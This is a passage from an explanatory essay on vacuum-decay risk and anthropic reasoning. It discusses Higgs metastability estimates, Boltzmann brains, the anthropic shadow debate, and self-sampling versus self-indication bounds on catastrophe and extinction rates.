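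Steingasser puts the lifetime of our vacuum at 10⁹⁸³ years. Uncertainty in the measured inputs gives a 68% confidence range of 10⁵⁵³ to 10²³⁹³ years. Even the lower end exceeds the 1.1 Gyr limit by more than 540 orders of magnitude.

The vacuum may not be metastable at all. Steudtner (2024), in *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculated how far each measured value would have to shift for λ to stay positive. The Higgs mass, measured at 125.20 ± 0.11 GeV, would have to exceed 127.85 GeV, which the measurement rules out. The top quark's mass would have to be below about 171.1 GeV. One method gives 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, less than two standard deviations away. Another gives 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, about five standard deviations away, but it relies on simulations, and the mass parameter they use may differ from the true mass by around 0.5 GeV. A stronger nuclear force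 would also stabilise the vacuum.

Recent work has not settled the question. In *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025) found that the theoretical uncertainty depends on how one organises the successive approximations. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) still places the measured values close to the boundary and does not rule out complete stability. According to Baer and Barger's *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), a future electron–positron collider could measure the top mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV.

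Undiscovered particles are a larger source of uncertainty than any of these masses, because the calculation extends the Standard Model to energies about ten trillion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider's. Steudtner describes several kinds of new particle that would make the vacuum completely stable, but Steingasser notes that extra particles that interact with the Higgs field much as the top quark does could make the instability start at much lower energies.

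The lifetime of 10⁹⁸³ years is therefore another P(X|A), where A includes the assumption that no such particles exist. The chance that this assumption is false is far greater than one in 10⁹⁸³, so almost all of the remaining risk lies in the case where it is false. Earth's formation date limits the natural decay rate to about 10⁻⁹ a year whatever particles exist, and so provides a much weaker but largely independent second argument of the kind Ord and colleagues recommend.

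### An argument that the vacuum must decay

Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, considered a reason to expect a much shorter lifetime. If the universe expands forever, its stars will burn out and ordinary observers will die with them. But quantum fluctuations in empty space should occasionally produce a working brain with false memories, which lasts only a moment. Physicists call these "Boltzmann brains". Page estimated the rate at around e^(−10⁴²) per unit of space and time, but even at that rate, such brains would outnumber ordinary observers without limit in an infinite future.

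Nearly all Boltzmann brains would have chaotic experiences. Ours are orderly, so Page counts them as strong evidence against any theory in which most observers are Boltzmann brains. A theory can avoid this conflict if the vacuum decays before too many of them form.

It would have to decay fast enough to outpace the expansion of space. In the distant future a region's volume will grow as e^(3Ht), where H is the final expansion rate, about one per 16 Gyr. If A now stands for the rate of bubble formation, as in Page's survival formula, and c = 1, the chance that a given place survives will fall as e^(−4πAt/(3H³)). The amount of space that remains shrinks only if the second exponent is larger than the first, which requires

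A > 9H⁴/(4π) ≈ (18 Gyr)⁻⁴.

A rate of about one bubble every 18 billion years in a cube 18 billion light years across would give the universe a half-life of at most 19 billion years and a present risk of at least 10⁻¹¹ a year. Page calculated that, with almost 7 billion people alive, this risk amounts to about seven expected deaths a century.

Page's minimum is compatible with the limit from Earth's formation date, which allows a risk about 90 times higher, but not with the Standard Model calculation. If the vacuum lasts 10⁵⁵³ years or more, it will decay much too late to keep Boltzmann brains from dominating.

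Page did not insist on decay as the solution, and thought the required rate seemed to need unnatural fine-tuning. Page also listed alternatives, including that the constants of physics change over time, so that Boltzmann brains stop forming, that quantum field theory does not apply to brains in this way, and that we have no right to assume we are typical observers.

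## Is Earth's survival evidence after all? The dispute over the anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's formation date because they thought Earth's survival was not evidence that such catastrophes are rare. If they were wrong about that, a one-line calculation gives a stronger limit on vacuum decay than theirs. The dispute grew out of a later paper, which Bostrom co-wrote, that applied the same concern to more familiar disasters.

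### The overconfidence factor

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the selection effect also distorts estimates of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions. Some of these events were survivable, so a few appear in our past, but the worst cannot. If an asteroid 100 km across had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. In the paper's view, we therefore cannot use the lack of such a crater to estimate how often such asteroids strike. The problem is most serious for hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from Earth's geological record.

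Their model has two quantities. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity's line survives it. There are two ways for us to be here: either no catastrophe happened, with probability 1 − P, or one happened and our ancestors survived, with probability PQ. Given that we exist, the probability of a catastrophe in our past is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

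Dividing the true chance P by this figure gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it, the probability that survivors find one in their past million years is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. This makes η 5.5, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is "5.5 times our initial estimate".

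As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, because survivors almost never find a catastrophe in their past, however common it is. Vacuum decay is the extreme case, with Q = 0. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence for such events, and called Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument "partially misleading" for overlooking this selection effect. They accepted the argument's other part, that nature produces far more of the relevant collisions than any accelerator could. They relied on Tegmark and Bostrom's limit for the natural rate of such catastrophes.

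### Thomas's reply

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the shadow is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". The argument uses a case called Supervolcano. Before each generation of Earthlings there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation. He knows Q, counts k eruptions in the geological record, and wants to estimate P. The probability of reaching the nth generation with exactly this many eruptions is

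C(n,k) (PQ)^k (1 − P)^(n−k) = Q^k × C(n,k) P^k (1 − P)^(n−k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n generations. Everything after Q^k is the ordinary formula for k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Q^k does not contain P, so it cannot favour one value of P over another. Jack should estimate P at about k/n, the frequency he observes, just as he would for a coin.

Thomas compares Q to a dog that barks at some fixed fraction of the heads in a series of coin tosses. If the dog never barks, there were probably few heads, but someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

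Jack's case seems different because a fatal eruption would have prevented his existence. To test whether this matters, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no such danger. Jill could have found Earth dead when she studied it, so its survival is clearly evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. She and Jack can share everything they know about Earth, Mars and the people on them. They then differ only in that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas argues that, whatever the value of P, someone with only the shared evidence is equally likely to be Jack or Jill. Learning which one they are therefore cannot change their estimate of P, so Jack should agree with Jill.

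The strength of this argument depends on how Earth came to be the planet under study. Thomas compares the problem to a medical study. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks before 100 is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas grants that neither case matches Jack's situation exactly. Jill's situation resembles the second, because Earth was her neighbour whether or not it survived.

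A thought experiment in Toby Crisford's earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, supports Thomas. In a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence, the player would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch do so about once in 1,000. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments for ignoring survival, came to agree that doing so was incoherent.

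In a 2024 online discussion of Thomas's paper, Will Howard proposed a game in which drawing a red ball means extinction, and argued that survivors should distrust their record of drawing no red balls because every survivor has one. Howard then simulated the game, found that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

### What the factor of 5.5 measures

If P is known to be 1/2 and Q is 1/10, survivors will on average find eruptions in only 1 generation in 11, so P is 5.5 times the frequency they find. It does not follow that survivors who don't know P and find this frequency should multiply it by 5.5.

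Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 generations and is deciding between P = 1/11 and P = 1/2. One part of his evidence favors 1/11, and the other favors 1/2.

| Evidence | Value of P favoured | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 generations | 1/11 | 79,000 to 1 |
| Given survival, there were just two eruptions | 1/2 | 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 5,200 to 1 |

Survival is strong evidence for the lower value because life would last 22 generations about 15% of the time at P = 1/11, but only about twice in a million at P = 1/2. That favors P = 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1. Given survival, two eruptions is the expected number at P = 1/2 but about nine times the expected number at P = 1/11, so the eruption count favors P = 1/2 by about 15 to 1. Combined, the odds are exactly those given by two heads in 22 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. Thomas argues that Ćirković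 and colleagues considered the evidence from the eruption count but left out the evidence from survival. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting new evidence without regard to how probable the hypotheses already were.

When Q = 0, Jack finds no eruptions, and Thomas says Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of zero will probably be a little too low, but the same is true of estimating a coin's chance of heads as zero after it lands tails 1,000 times in a row.

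### A shorter route to a limit on vacuum decay

For vacuum decay, Thomas's approach needs only the age of the universe, 13.7 Gyr in the figures of the time. If decay strikes at a constant rate, the probability that it has spared us so far is

e^(−13.7/τ).

Setting this equal to 5%, 1% and 0.1% gives the limits in the right-hand column. Thomas states only the 95% limit, 4.5 Gyr.

| Confidence | Tegmark and Bostrom: formation date, with survival taken for granted | Thomas's likelihood: survival for 13.7 Gyr |
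|---|---|---|
| 95% | τ > 2.5 Gyr | τ > 4.6 Gyr |
| 99% | τ > 1.6 Gyr | τ > 3.0 Gyr |
| 99.9% | τ > 1.1 Gyr | τ > 2.0 Gyr |

Tegmark and Bostrom's precaution therefore weakens their limits by less than a factor of two. It does so because they use only how much later Earth formed than other planets, while Thomas uses the whole history of the universe. In Thomas's approach, the formation date does not affect the limit. A planet that formed 5 Gyr after the Big Bang and had observers today would give the same limit, because it would also have had to escape decay for 13.7 Gyr.

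In practice, the difference is small. At the 99.9% limit, the chance of decay in the next billion years falls from about 60% to 39%, and the bound on accelerator risk falls by a little under half. If the danger from bubbles grows with the fourth power of time, survival for 13.7 Gyr gives a limit of about 8.5 Gyr at 99.9% confidence, close to the 8 Gyr that the formation date gives in the toy case.

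The example of Jill does not apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble that destroyed Earth would reach Mars within minutes, and no bystander anywhere could watch from outside and report back. Thomas's argument about vacuum decay therefore has to rest on general principles about evidence, on which the two sides disagree.

### Should a more populous universe count as more likely?

In the earlier example of two universes, the quiet one had 20,000 times as many inhabited planets as the violent one. Philosophers have two standard rules for such cases.

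The self-sampling assumption is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Under this rule, finding a clean record doesn't change the relative likelihood of the two universes, because every observer in either universe has one.

Under the self-indication assumption, one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, so the quiet universe becomes 20,000 times as likely as the violent one. Someone who picked one planet in advance and watched it survive would get the same factor.

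The two columns of limits differ in the same way. The derivation of the 2005 limits gave each combination of formation time t_p and delay t_o the weight f_p(t_p) f_o(t_o) e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ). Let Z(τ) be the sum of these weights, which is proportional to the number of planets that end up with observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, one divides by Z(τ), because we could have been any of those observers, and this gives Tegmark and Bostrom's rescaled distribution. Under the self-indication assumption, one also multiplies by Z(τ), because more observers make a hypothesis more likely. The two factors cancel, which leaves e^(−13.7/τ) for a planet with Earth's dates.

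The self-sampling assumption supports Tegmark and Bostrom only if the universe is large enough to contain observers at every value of τ under consideration. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor considers a universe with a single inhabited world that goes through a cold war. The chance of surviving it is either 1% or 90%, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely beforehand. People alive afterwards should favour the safer hypothesis by 90 to 1. Both anthropic assumptions give this answer.

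The decay rate must also be the same everywhere. If some regions of one vast universe had stable vacuums and others did not, most observers would live in the stable regions, and a random observer should expect to be in one. Survival would then count fully as evidence even under the self-sampling assumption. In the usual picture of vacuum decay, the laws of physics fix a single rate, so only those who think the laws vary from place to place can reconcile the two sides this way.

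Lukas Finnveden found a much smaller disagreement in an example with two periods. Each planet faces a risk of either 1/2 or 1/10 between the periods, and the two risks seem equally likely at first. If survival were not evidence, the probability of the higher risk would stay at 50%. For someone alive in the second period, the self-indication assumption puts it at 36%, while the self-sampling assumption puts it at 39% with two planets and 41% with an unlimited number. Survival keeps most of its weight as evidence because some people in the example live before the danger, which makes being alive afterwards informative. Finnveden's result does not carry over to vacuum decay, because nobody was alive during the first 9 Gyr of Earth's prehistory, when a bubble could have prevented the planet from forming.

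### The price of each rule

The self-sampling assumption requires choosing a reference class, the group from which we imagine ourselves drawn. Tegmark and Bostrom compare us with observers at all times in the history of the universe. If the group included only observers who live 13.7 Gyr after the Big Bang, everyone in it would have escaped decay for equally long. The factor e^(−13.7/τ) would apply to all of them and cancel, so Earth's formation date would set no limit on τ.

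Crisford's essay makes a similar complaint about the anthropic shadow. In its model, the shadow appears in full only if the group of observers is restricted to those at the same point in their planet's history. The essay quotes Bostrom's own standard, from *Anthropic Bias*, that respectable anthropic conclusions should not depend much on the choice of group. The 2005 limit meets this standard only if there is a good reason to include observers from other times.

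The self-indication assumption largely avoids this problem but creates another, known as the presumptuous philosopher problem. Given two theories of the universe that fit the data equally well, anyone who accepts the assumption must strongly prefer the one with more observers, even without further evidence.

Thomas derives the simple likelihood from the principle that one's confidence in an outcome should match its known chance, without using the self-indication assumption. This principle becomes ambiguous when the outcome affects how many people exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world will contain 10 people or 100, and Jacob exists either way. Someone who does not know who they are might give each outcome a probability of 1/2. If they then learn "I am Jacob", they should favour the smaller world by 10 to 1, since a random person is more likely to be Jacob there. Their confidence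 can therefore match the coin's known chance before they learn who they are or afterwards, but not both.

Thomas chooses afterwards, arguing that ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people a toss will eventually bring into existence. For vacuum decay, this means that for any given τ, our initial confidence that this region would last 13.7 Gyr should equal the chance that it would, e^(−13.7/τ). The calculation concerns this region in particular, so it doesn't matter whether observers also exist elsewhere.

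The choice is easier to accept for coins than for the vacuum. Jacob can know who he is before he looks at the coin, but nobody can know who they are while still wondering whether the vacuum lasted until their birth. Thomas would reply that the strength of evidence does not depend on whether one could have lacked it. Defenders of the self-sampling assumption can agree and still say that we should go by the chances before we know who we are. Thomas expects this step to be controversial.

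### Which rule did the 2005 paper use?

Tegmark and Bostrom name neither assumption. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, calls their limit an example of the "SIA counterargument", the reply to the anthropic shadow based on the self-indication assumption. But their mathematics does not fit this description, because they normalize the distribution of formation times separately for each τ, which removes any advantage a quiet universe would gain from having more observers. With the self-indication assumption, their limit would have been 4.6 Gyr at 95% confidence instead of 2.5 Gyr.

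Later in the same essay, Turchin accurately describes the limit as an argument from "early observerhood": if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would appear early, and we did not. This reasoning uses the self-sampling assumption.

Turchin also argues that the self-indication assumption does not remove the shadow altogether. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and ten others are certain to survive, about 100 of the dangerous planets will last, so an observer is ten times as likely to live on one of them as on a safe one. This is correct, but it does not show that survival is weak evidence, because the dangerous planets initially outnumbered the safe ones by 1,000 to 1 and survival cut that ratio to 10 to 1. Thomas's likelihood would have the same effect on the same starting odds. Turchin accepts that the self-indication assumption is a strong argument against extreme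 cases such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

### The same dispute about human extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall faced the problem when they estimated the natural extinction risk of *Homo sapiens* in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019). As Thomas explains, they start with a constant yearly risk μ, so the chance of surviving the 200,000 years since our species appeared is e^(−200,000μ). Our survival therefore favours a risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one.

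They then allow for the possibility that humans had to exist for some time before they could study their own past, perhaps until they had language, writing or science. If that moment came at t_obs, and one takes for granted that humans reached it, only the years since then count as evidence:

e^(−μ(200,000 − t_obs)).

If humans became observers 20,000 years ago, the annual extinction risk that the evidence disfavours by a million to one rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 1,400. If they became observers only today, their past survival is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that observer selection is unlikely to bias the estimate much as long as observers may have appeared early.

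Thomas replies that a high extinction rate would have made humans unlikely to reach t_obs at all. The full evidence is that humans have survived for 200,000 years and became observers in that time. The probability of this evidence is e^(−200,000μ) multiplied by the chance that humans who survive this long become observers. That chance does not depend on μ, so the original estimate is unchanged.

Turchin objects from the opposite direction, arguing that only people who can understand the anthropic shadow should count as observers and that such people have existed for about 50 years. By the same formula, our survival record would then be million-to-one evidence only against risks of 28% a year or more. The bound from the same history can therefore differ by a factor of 4,000, depending on who counts as an observer.

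### Counting existence and selection together

A recent proposal combines the two considerations. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a reasoner called Alice. They treat her evidence as two facts: that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is that person rather than someone else. The probability of the evidence is then

P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists).

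In their example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Her birth there is evidence that Wales has a large share of the two countries' combined population. If she began by treating every possible share as equally likely, the probability that Wales is the more populous country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. But her birth is not, by itself, evidence that the combined population is large, because a larger population makes it more likely that someone exactly like Alice exists but less likely that a random selection would pick her.

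Brewer and colleagues developed the method for questions about life on other planets, but it also applies to the two universes. The quiet universe is 20,000 times as likely to contain someone with exactly our memories at a given place in its population, but such a person is 20,000 times less likely to be the one selected. These factors cancel, so the evidence favours neither universe. For vacuum decay, their method again gives Tegmark and Bostrom's rescaled distribution and the weaker limits, provided that the universe is large and has the same decay rate throughout.

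Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. They support this claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to future work. A class restricted to observers living 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang would arguably be too small for a question about when observers tend to appear, which would give Tegmark and Bostrom a reason to include other times.
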